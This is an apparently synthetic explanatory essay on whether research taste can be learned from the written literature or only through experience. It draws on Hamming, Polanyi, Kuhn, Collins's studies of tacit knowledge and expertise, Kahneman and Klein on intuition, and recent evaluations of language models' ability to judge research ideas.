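# Can research taste be learned from the literature, or only from experience?

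## What is research taste, and what is the disagreement?

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. A researcher might have a month of computing time and five plausible experiments that each need two weeks, so only two can run. All five are competent proposals, so technical skill is not enough to choose between them, and the results that would show which to choose will come only after the month is over.

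Senior researchers have a reputation for choosing well in such cases, and many find their choices hard to explain. People disagree about where this ability comes from. One view is that it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put into words and perhaps cannot, and that it builds up only over years of trying things and watching some of them fail. The other view is that the written record (papers, reviews, citations, journal decisions, textbooks and public discussion) contains enough of it for an attentive reader to learn it. That reader might be a language model, an AI system trained on very large collections of text.

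### The parts of taste

People who discuss research taste still cite *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming asked why so few scientists do significant work when many of their colleagues are as able and industrious. Much of his answer concerned the choice of problem. He argued that a problem's importance depends on having "a reasonable attack" as well as on its consequences. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, he said, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody had an attack. In his account, great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems that they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea suggests a way to solve one. Choosing a problem well therefore depends on the methods available at the time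 as well as the stakes.

Hamming drew on biographies and on the people he had watched at Los Alamos and Bell Labs. He was a good observer, but his evidence over-represents people who had already succeeded, and it cannot cleanly separate the effects of judgment from those of drive or luck. He accepted that luck played a part but argued that the same people succeed too often for luck to be the only explanation.

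His subject was mostly problem choice, the part of research taste concerned with which question to work on. The researcher with five possible experiments has usually made that choice already. She now needs experimental taste, the ability to decide which experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from them. This involves several skills, starting with picking an experiment whose result depends on which hypothesis is true, because otherwise she learns nothing from it. She also has to predict roughly how likely each result is, because a result that everybody expects is hardly worth two weeks. Once she has the results, she has to tell a real anomaly from noise or a bug in the code, and decide whether to pursue the line of work further or drop it.

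Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, divide the subject in nearly the same way. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measure only the experimental component. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the AI developer Anthropic on automating its own research, puts more emphasis on recognising dead ends, which it counts as part of taste along with picking the problems that matter and knowing which findings to believe.

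These parts differ in how soon a researcher finds out whether she was right. She can often tell within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed. She may need a full year to learn whether a problem deserved a year of work, and even then the outcome may depend more on luck or execution than on her choice of problem. Over a career, she therefore gets plenty of practice at designing experiments but rather little at choosing problems.

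Judging ideas is also a different ability from producing them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, put the distinction into symbols. They define the potential impact of a paper p as the sum of the new citations one expects it to collect in each year after publication:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t, and E marks an expected value. A model's capability as a judge is the share of paper pairs, matched by field and date, in which it picks the paper with the larger I. Its capability as a source of ideas is the average I of the follow-up ideas it proposes when given a starting paper. By these definitions, a model can score high on either measure and low on the other, just as a referee may reliably spot the best of five proposals without being able to write any of them.

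In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents using six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. AI judges rated 194 of these sound, valuable and new. But when each agent ranked its own five proposals, Kanke found no evidence that its top choice was better than the proposal it had written first.

### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers build these models in stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and each stage gives a model a different chance to acquire taste.

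Pretraining comes first and takes a lot of computing power. The model predicts each next piece of an immense body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. That text includes papers, textbooks and arguments between researchers. To predict how a sentence continues after "we abandoned this approach because", a model has to learn something about why researchers abandon approaches. How much it learns is part of the disagreement.

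Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. An off-the-shelf model has not been fine-tuned for that task. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced social science articles to short pitches that gave only the research question and its theoretical framing. Each training example labelled a pitch with the prestige tier of the journal that had accepted the article. In management research they had 4,479 examples. Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce the right label, and the test uses pitches from outside the training set.

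In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers or actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Tong and colleagues show a model two abstracts, let it reason, and give it a reward of one if it names the paper with more citations and zero if it does not. The same technique can reward a model for the results of experiments it runs itself, in which case it learns from experience rather than from the literature. A reader therefore cannot tell which side of the dispute a study supports just from its use of reinforcement learning.

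Finally, a finished model can use the text in its context without any change to its weights. In Jaffe and Sherburn's trials, a model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and writes a report, and the model reads the report and plans the next experiment. The model can learn a good deal within a run, but what it learns is lost when the run ends unless someone saves the notes or trains on them. Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from its own work after release, would remove that limit.

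### Four positions

With these ways of learning laid out, the plain opposition between reading and experience turns into four positions:

- The experience view: taste comes only from a long run of one's own choices and their results, and no amount of reading replaces it.
- The absorption view: the written record holds taste, and pretraining on that record is enough for a model to acquire it.
- The extraction view: the written record holds taste, but pretraining leaves it unused, and further training on the record has to draw it out.
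- The divided view: the parts of taste differ, so that a model or a person can learn some of them from the record and others only by doing research.

Supporters of the experience view often cite Hamming, who recalled a very clever man at Bell Labs who was always in the library, could supply references on anything, and would never have an effect named after him "because he read too much". But Hamming still advised scientists to read to find out what the problems are, and to think a problem through themselves before reading other people's solutions. A forum comment, *Research is exploration*, also traces taste to experience of experiments, and adds that it loses value as the frontier of a field moves on. The comment allows the experience to be indirect, though, through textbooks or interviews with experts. If second-hand experience counts, a model that has read millions of accounts of experiments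 has a great deal of it, so a strict experience view has to deny that it counts.

The strict view would be supported if veterans chose better than well-read beginners, and if models stayed near chance on new ideas however much they read but improved once they could run experiments and retain what they learned. A model that had never run an experiment but judged unfamiliar ideas as well as veterans do would be strong evidence against it. Both views appear in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, where Tong and colleagues write that taste depends on sustained research experience and then set out to train it from citation counts.

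The absorption view would gain strong support if an off-the-shelf model matched experts and better pretraining improved its judgment. Anthropic comes close to this view when it suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability", one that systems fail at for a time and then get good at. In the same essay, though, it leaves open that what separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing and data at all. A model that knew a field's literature thoroughly but still chose between the field's open questions at random would be strong evidence against absorption.

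Such tests are easy to spoil through contamination, which occurs when a test's answers appear in a model's training text. A model that has read how a line of work turned out is remembering, so its success is not evidence of foresight. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, therefore used papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the stated training cutoff of every model they tested. Gong and colleagues used articles from after June 2025, but still warn that developers do not disclose all their training data.

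Gong and colleagues state the extraction view most clearly, in that same work on journal tiers. They point out that individual reviewers agree only slightly more than they would by chance, yet over decades a field sorts thousands of papers into fairly stable ranks. On their account, taste was "always being deposited in the institutional record", as a pattern that no individual could spell out. They argue that off-the-shelf models miss this pattern because written criteria do not convey tacit standards and training on human preferences pushes models towards agreeable, lenient verdicts.

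Useful evidence would be a large gain on fresh material after a modest amount of further training of the same model. A few thousand labelled pitches can hardly teach a model economics, so such a gain would suggest that the model already had most of what it needed. The gain would mean much less if it disappeared in later years or under a different measure of quality, since the model might then have learned only what certain journals tend to publish. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses a firmer measure of quality, scores from public leaderboards. It pairs competing ideas whose scores are known and tests whether fine-tuning can teach a small model to pick the winner without running the experiment.

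The divided view is the easiest to believe, but almost any mixed result fits it unless it specifies in advance which parts of taste are learned from the literature and which from experience. The speed of feedback suggests a tentative division. Experimental taste is natural to learn by doing because results come quickly. Problem choice is hard to learn in a single career because results come slowly. It might be easier to learn from the literature, which records the outcomes of many careers, or it may be that nobody learns it well. The divided view would gain support if a model were strong in one part of taste and weak in another, and different kinds of training improved each. If a single kind of training improved every part together, there would be little reason to divide the subject.

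### Five yardsticks

No study can measure the worth of an idea directly, so each uses a proxy. Five proxies are in common use.

The most direct standard for research taste is expert preference, which means asking experienced researchers which of two proposals they would rather see pursued, but experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the verdicts the researchers held with strong confidence. These steps raised agreement with a researcher outside the exercise from 53%, close to chance, to 68%. Researchers' choices in their own projects are no safer as a standard. In a small pilot by Trehan and Chopra, ten people saw a project's results and two possible next steps, one from the project's own paper and one from a similar paper. They picked the step from the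 project's own paper in 61% of 95 choices. Trehan and Chopra therefore do not treat that step as the correct answer.

Citations combine the judgments of a whole research community and exist for millions of papers. But they also reflect the laboratory's fame, the venue's prestige and personal connections, and they take years to accumulate. Comparing papers from the same field and year, as Tong and colleagues do, makes the counts fairer but does not by itself remove the effect of fame.

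Journal tier reflects a decision that editors made at the time, so it avoids the long wait. But it rates the journal rather than the article, so a dull article in a leading journal counts as exceptional. Editors also judged the finished paper, including its methods and findings, while the model is given only the question and the framing. A good question with a disappointing result may therefore have ended up in a lower tier.

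The actual outcome of an experiment is closest to what taste is supposed to predict. Jaffe and Sherburn use it to calculate a compute multiplier, which is the computing an expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the researcher needs. This measure only works when an experiment produces a score soon, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed their tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback. A good score also doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving. Even a clear pass or fail can mislead. In a case from Kanke, four sets of agents tested the same claim about one paper, and reviewers read all four results as support for the claim. Three sets had required a difference of 5 percentage points for success and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

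Another measure is whether a model, given the literature up to some date, produces ideas that resemble what researchers went on to publish. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found that AI agents reached about 18% of the human level on this measure. One objection is that it counts a good idea as a miss if nobody happened to take it up. Zhong and colleagues checked this with blinded expert reviews. The proposals that matched no human paper fared worst, which suggests they were generally weak rather than overlooked. *Priced Guidance* (2026) addresses the objection by using a looser test alongside a strict test of whether a model has recovered a real paper's idea. The looser test accepts a different mechanism if the proposal pursues the same direction and is "equally sensible".

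The choice of how to measure research taste can bias the comparison between learning from the literature and learning from experience. Citations and journal tiers are part of the written record, so a model's success at predicting them after training on them shows that the record is consistent with itself. The model may have learned what a community rewards without learning what works. Actual research outcomes are a fairer test, but they are scarcest for problem choice, where the disagreement is sharpest.

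### Why the answer matters

AI agents already write much of the code at the leading AI companies and run a growing number of experiments. But a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, cited by Kanke, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. How soon agents could take on these decisions depends on where taste comes from, and assumptions about taste affect forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of how experimental taste improves into one existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligent AI moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9.

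If the extraction view is right, the missing judgment may be cheap to supply. Gong and colleagues trained evaluators for eight fields for about $80 in fees and 72 hours of processor time. More text or more training on the record won't supply it if the experience view is right, and fully automated research may have to wait for systems that learn on the job, only as fast as research produces results.

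## Can tacit knowledge be passed on in words?

The experience view draws on an older claim in the philosophy of science, that people pick up tacit knowledge only by working beside those who have it. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, made the claim famous. If it is right, someone who only reads papers learns the conclusions of good researchers but not the judgment behind them.

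### Polanyi and Kuhn

Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was the bicycle. In *Personal Knowledge*, published in 1958, he worked out what a cyclist does to stay upright. When she starts to fall to one side she steers towards that side, and the resulting curve throws her back up. For an angle of imbalance θ and a speed v, the radius r of the curve has to satisfy roughly

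1/r = g tan θ / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The faster she goes, the gentler the turn she needs. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, tried to explain why tacit knowledge is hard to describe. A skilled person relies on many details while attending to the whole they make up, and she can report only what she attends to. Polanyi argued that a detail loses its meaning if she turns her full attention to it, as when a pianist starts watching her fingers and stumbles. Similarly, a researcher who glances at a graph and feels that something is off may be relying on the scatter of the points and on many earlier graphs without attending to any of them. The reasons she gives when pressed may not be the real reasons for her reaction.

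Polanyi also applied the idea to the choice of problems. According to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, searching is either unnecessary, because you already know what you're looking for, or futile, because you wouldn't recognise it if you found it. Scientists do find good problems, so Polanyi concluded that they must have some inkling of an answer they can't yet state, which is very nearly what people now call research taste.

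Polanyi thought that scientists acquire tacit knowledge through apprenticeship. If nobody can describe a skill in detail, a master can't teach it through instructions and has to teach it by example. The apprentice watches and imitates, and without noticing picks up rules that the master doesn't know he follows. Polanyi believed this explained why new universities around the world taught the content of science successfully while research took root slowly, and mostly where people had trained in Europe or come from there. That pattern fits his theory, but a shortage of money and equipment could also explain it.

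Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave a more detailed account of how such knowledge is learned in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), especially in a postscript he wrote in 1969. He observed that physics students often read a chapter, feel that they have understood it perfectly, and then can't solve the problems at the end, because they haven't yet learned to see a new problem as like one they have already solved. Newton's second law, f = ma, is a template that takes a different form in each case. For a falling body it becomes mg = m d²s/dt², and for a pendulum of length l, mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt². There is no rule for getting from the template to the right version for an unfamiliar case. Students work through solved examples, which Kuhn called exemplars, until the resemblances become obvious to them. Kuhn called the result tacit knowledge, borrowing Polanyi's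 term, and held that students get it by doing science rather than by acquiring rules for doing it.

Kuhn's account suggests that students can acquire some tacit knowledge from textbooks, though people usually count him on the side of experience. Textbooks are full of what he called exemplars, or model problems with their solutions. A student can work through these without a laboratory or a teacher beside her, as long as she can check her answers. Language models are trained in a similar way, on worked solutions in pretraining and on scored problems in reinforcement learning. The parallel is weaker for research, where there are no known answers to check against.

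### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist of science Harry Collins studied how laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, after others had described it in print. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The laser was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built one could build another of the simpler type in a few days.

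In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all had contact with a laboratory that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Of the twelve transfers he traced, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a time, and eleven grew out of an earlier tie, such as past exchanges of information or a personal acquaintance. Go-betweens were no help, and two people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

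The papers were inadequate partly because the builders withheld information. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article proves its authors got the device working but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw each other as rivals, and one scientist admitted to giving visitors true but incomplete information. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the machining impossible, and Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes roughly filed to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium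 banister rail.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a further detail. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long one has too much inductance, a resistance to sudden changes in current. A newcomer working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench and use a long lead. Someone who had spent time with a successful group would copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode, perhaps without knowing why. Only later were the two habits generally understood in terms of inductance.

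Collins's study is small and covers about the first eighteen months of a new technique, and he called the case unusually well suited to his thesis. The study also can't distinguish knowledge that nobody could write down from knowledge that people chose to withhold. People passed on some of the knowledge missing from publications by telephone, so part of the contrast is between published and spoken words. By 1974 an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from an unusually full article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and it began by phoning the people who wrote it.

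Western laboratories did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire until 1999, some twenty years after the Russian work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

These cases bear more on experimental taste than on problem choice. The laser builders had already picked their problem and needed a sense of which details to worry about. Only one incidental fact bears on the value of the problem itself. The first journal to receive Origin's article rejected it because the referee found it not particularly interesting.

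### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins came to think that Polanyi's term covered several different things, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divides it into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if they made the effort, and the banister rail is an example. Such knowledge stays unspoken because one person holds it back, doesn't realise that the other lacks it, or hasn't yet noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. A cyclist in traffic needs both balance and the local understanding of who gives way to whom.

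Much of research taste seems to be relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but seldom is. For example, a supervisor who warns a student off a dataset because its labels are unreliable is putting some of her taste into words. Researchers could often explain why they dropped a project too, but few of these reasons are published, so someone who learns only from the literature misses most of them.

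Very little of taste seems somatic. Good hands help a chemist carry out an experiment, but they don't help in choosing it. The feel for what is feasible that comes from years at the bench may be an exception, since Hamming's "reasonable attack" depends on feasibility. In research done entirely on computers, even that exception mostly disappears.

Collective knowledge is the best case for the view that research taste comes only from experience. Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. A university physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it "professionally done". The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper read like a type of attack on relativity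 that physicists had long stopped answering. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgments over years as members of small groups, mostly by talking.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) gives a more extreme case. Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose reputation had collapsed, published a paper in 1996 that linked gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around the community and found that no one else had read it. Even so, the software that screens submissions to the main physics preprint server let the paper through in 2015.

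Physicists exercise a form of taste when they decide what deserves attention before anyone has checked it. But several of their reasons leave written traces, including journal names, publication records and citation patterns. Journal decisions also reflect their collective judgment. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources, but they object that a statistical filter of this sort would exclude every radical new idea. That is a real danger, though a physicist who ignores unfamiliar authors runs the same risk, and one of Collins's respondents volunteered that he might be missing an unknown Einstein.

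### Learning from talk without practice

Collins also made an argument for the other side. By the late 1990s he had spent so much time with gravitational wave physicists that he could discuss their work with them over lunch, although he could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus. He called this interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea to a dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins answered that a community has to play tennis before a language of tennis can exist, but an individual can learn that language from players without ever playing.

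The strong form of the hypothesis is that such a person could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. The weaker form is hard to reject. They point out that peer review and grant assessment depend on it, because reviewers routinely judge work that they don't do themselves.

To test himself, Collins answered seven technical questions from a gravitational wave physicist, who sent the same questions to another physicist in the field. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not decide which was his, and two picked him as the real physicist. The ban on mathematical questions helped him, as did the organisers' editing of the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

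In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more people. Four specialists marked each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32. Three gravitational wave physicists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17. The best of the astronomers had relied on seminars, papers read for review and policy committees, and semi-popular articles. The astronomers are the exercise's closest test of what people learn by reading, and they scored well below the physicists. But they read only occasionally, while busy with other work, so their scores are poor evidence about what thorough reading could do.

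Both tests were tiny, and their questions mostly concerned known physics, such as what a more powerful laser would do to a detector's sensitivity. None were about what the field should work on next. Collins came closer to that question in a 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational wave observatory. Collins argued that LIGO should do more research on noise with its 40-metre prototype before it built detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the rest of the improvement needed. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors needed. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise. He considered this "technical noise", which meant hard and boring work but no fundamental obstacle.

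Both men understood the point and disagreed about whether it deserved research first, which is a question of taste. LIGO built the large detectors, and an upgraded version of them detected gravitational waves in 2015, so Barish's judgment held up. Collins had found a weak spot in an expert's argument without having practised physics, but his case came from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. Experienced physicists therefore disagreed about the question too. Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis on his own and got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

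Collins's expertise also faded once he went to fewer meetings. In the 2015 test he marked the physicists wrong on the reasons for putting a detector underground. He thought the main problem was changes in air density caused by wind. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but specialists had since come to worry more about ripples in the ground. He documents the change with two published passages, from 2000 and 2011, so a diligent reader could have caught it. He felt more keenly that he had lost touch with the people in the field. When the first detection came in, he saved emails from 45 people but roughly knew only 20 of them, so he could not tell how seriously to take much of what he read. He thought a few conversations could repair the technical gaps, but that it takes years to learn a community's competences and biases.

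### The cost of writing things down

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray replied to Polanyi in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that people leave much of what they know unwritten because writing it down isn't worth the cost. They also complained that scholars used the word "tacit" far too freely. A group may have a codebook, a shared stock of manuals and standard terms, that its members know too well to consult. An observer who never sees anyone open it will mistake their knowledge for tacit knowledge. Where no codebook exists, they argued, the reason is often the cost of writing one, so how much gets written down changes with the costs and rewards.

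A small calculation brings out the idea. Suppose a usable written description costs F to produce and c for each person who learns from it, while teaching in person costs d for each learner. With n learners, writing is cheaper when

F + nc < nd, or n > F/(d − c), provided that d is larger than c.

In a small field whose methods keep changing, few people would use a full written description, and someone would have to rewrite it after every change, so people visit each other instead. The TEA laser fits this well. At first it had few builders and an unsettled design, and the article with part numbers came later. However, this reasoning leaves out who does the writing. Origin's staff would have had to write the full description, while other laboratories would have had most of the benefit.

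Cost can't be the only reason knowledge stays tacit. The early builders couldn't have described the importance of inductance before they noticed it, however much they were paid. Cowan, David and Foray set aside knowledge that nobody could articulate at any price, which is the kind Polanyi cared about most. Their argument applies best to the relational part of taste, where it suggests that the written record could be much richer than it is. AI agents may make a richer record affordable, since they can write up every step of their work for very little. The coding agents in Jaffe and Sherburn's trials already report on each experiment, though a report can contain only what the agent noticed.

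### From rules to examples

Even if part of research taste can't be put into words, it may still be learnable from text, because people and models can learn patterns that a text never explains. For example, few English speakers can explain why "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but they follow the rule when they write, and a model trained on their writing follows it too.

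Polanyi claims that a researcher can't state the rule that takes her from the situation she faces to the choice she makes. Someone who wanted to program her judgment into a computer by hand would need that rule. A learner that works from examples needs only many such situations, each paired with her choice, and it adjusts itself until its own choices match hers. Polanyi's apprentice learns in the same way, since he picks up rules that his master doesn't know.

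Collins (2024) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that programmers in the 1980s interviewed experts and tried to turn their knowledge into rules, but the resulting programs failed tests designed to expose tacit knowledge. Neural networks, the type of system behind today's language models, learn from examples instead, which Collins accepts is "much closer to human socialisation". Budding (2025) goes further in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* and argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. By his definition, roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state explains why it behaves in line with the rule across many cases. The definition comes from the study of language, so Budding's argument shows that a model can have tacit knowledge, but not that any model has research taste.

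Whether research taste can be learned from the literature therefore depends on how fully it records the situations researchers faced and the choices they made. The early laser papers left out the length of a lead because their authors didn't know it mattered. When a physicist discounts an email because of who sent it, she uses information that no paper contains. The record of choices is often incomplete too, since an article reports the experiment that someone ran and rarely mentions the ones she rejected. How serious these gaps are is an empirical question, which can't be settled by arguing that the rules behind good judgment can't be stated.

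### Collins on language models

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described science as "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate pieces of information. Although language is what language models learn best, he has doubts about them because of the social setting in which they learn. In his 2024 article he imagines a newborn child, fully conscious and able to read, who is given the entire internet but no guidance about what to trust. He thinks the child would form no stable picture of the world. In his view, people get that stability from families, and later from groups of specialists, which restrict what a newcomer hears and vouch for it.

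Collins and Thorne apply this to the frontier of research. New ideas start in conversation within small groups and reach print later, if they survive. A model trained on text therefore gets them late, and without the conversations in which specialists decided what to take seriously. By the time an idea is written down, researchers at the frontier have moved on to newer ones. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute there.

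Collins and Thorne's main test used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the last box doubles the chance of winning a car. They set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried recommended switching. All ten people who gave usable answers considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. This tests attention to context, and a trick question is very different from a research decision. Their conclusion that models fail whenever a question has not been discussed in writing is too strong, because models released since then have solved many problems that had no written solution.

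In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) report a more relevant test, from the field Collins knows best. They asked a set of models to write up a supposed LIGO discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. No neutron star can have more than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models objected. None pointed out that LIGO could not detect such a heavy system because the frequency of its waves would be too low. Collins and colleagues call the result disappointing but perhaps not so surprising, because it takes expertise to write such a prompt and mainstream discussion would not normally include one. But the neutron star mass limit is standard published physics, so it was probably in the models' training data and most of them failed to use it. The prompt also told them to write a paper rather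 than to judge the claim, which encourages compliance. Their failure over the neutron star fits the extraction view at least as well as the experience view.

*More problems of large language models*, a follow-up from June 2026, sorts such failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the sources models get their information from. Better sources could correct faults of that kind, and Collins and Thorne do not treat the gap as permanent. They can imagine a model that joins a community of physicists and learns from its conversations, as Collins did. The model would first need broad training in physics, and its exposure to the conversations would need some structure, as a student's does. They count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation, so a laboratory that trained a model on its internal messages would already be giving it some of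 the talk that published papers leave out.

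## Does experience make scientists better judges of ideas?

The experience view depends on scientists judging ideas better the longer they do research. Judgment improves with experience in some professions, but in others people with decades of practice become more confident without judging much better.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Klein had spent his career studying it at its best, for instance in the commanders of fire crews, while Kahneman had spent his showing how often it fails. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes. The expert also needs an adequate chance to learn those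 cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Fire commanders meet both conditions, because a building that is about to collapse usually gives some warning and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Stock pickers fail the first, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved the price. Long-range political forecasters seem to fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed such experts for about fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

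Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues they used. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to build a training programme for new nurses. The nurses had learned things from experience that they couldn't have read at the time, but much of that knowledge could be written down once researchers had interviewed them.

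The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. His standard example of a wicked one is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the infection from patient to patient on his hands. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. When the two differ systematically, the environment is wicked and more experience may not help.

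By this standard, small experiments are a fairly kind environment. Results come quickly and don't depend much on what the researcher hoped for. Choosing problems is more wicked. A researcher learns how her chosen projects turned out but not how the rejected ones would have gone. If an early attempt with some method goes badly, she may avoid the method and never discover that it usually works, which Hogarth and colleagues call the "hot stove" effect. She may also give her best student and most of her attention to a project she believes in. If it succeeds, she can't tell how much the idea contributed, but she becomes more confident in her judgment, as the typhoid doctor did.

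Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists physicists and mathematicians among professionals with real expertise, along with chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges. The review puts stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the poor performers. But Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that a professional is skilled at some of her tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A physicist could similarly be excellent at telling whether a calculation is right and mediocre at telling whether it was worth doing. She could not learn this from how confident she feels, because confidence often depends on how neatly the evidence fits together and is a poor guide to accuracy.

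### How much one career can teach

Even with honest feedback, a career contains few choices of problem. Suppose a scientist finishes three projects a year for 20 years, which gives her 60 outcomes. Her projects are of two kinds, and she tries each kind 30 times. One kind succeeds 30% of the time and the other 20%, so on average she sees nine successes of the first kind and six of the second. Luck moves these numbers around. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates, a measure of how far luck typically shifts it, is

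√(0.3 × 0.7/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points, while the true difference is only 10. In about one such career in seven, the worse kind of project would actually produce more successes than the better kind. For the true difference to be twice the standard error, she would need about 148 projects of each kind, which is nearly a century of work.

She could learn about larger differences. If the success rates were 50% and 10%, the standard error would still be about 11 points but the gap would be 40, and she would almost certainly notice it. A career can therefore teach her to avoid very bad kinds of project, but successes and failures alone can't teach her the finer distinctions that people usually have in mind when they praise a colleague's taste.

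The calculation leaves out much of what she learns from a project beyond whether it succeeded. She finds out which step failed and why, and a project that failed because of a contaminated sample is hardly evidence against its idea. She also gets many smaller results along the way. If she runs one small experiment a week, she has about 1,000 outcomes after 20 years, and the standard error for two kinds of experiment with the same success rates falls below 3 points. That is plenty for learning which experiments tend to work. It helps less with choosing problems, because a question can lead to years of clean experiments and still turn out not to matter.

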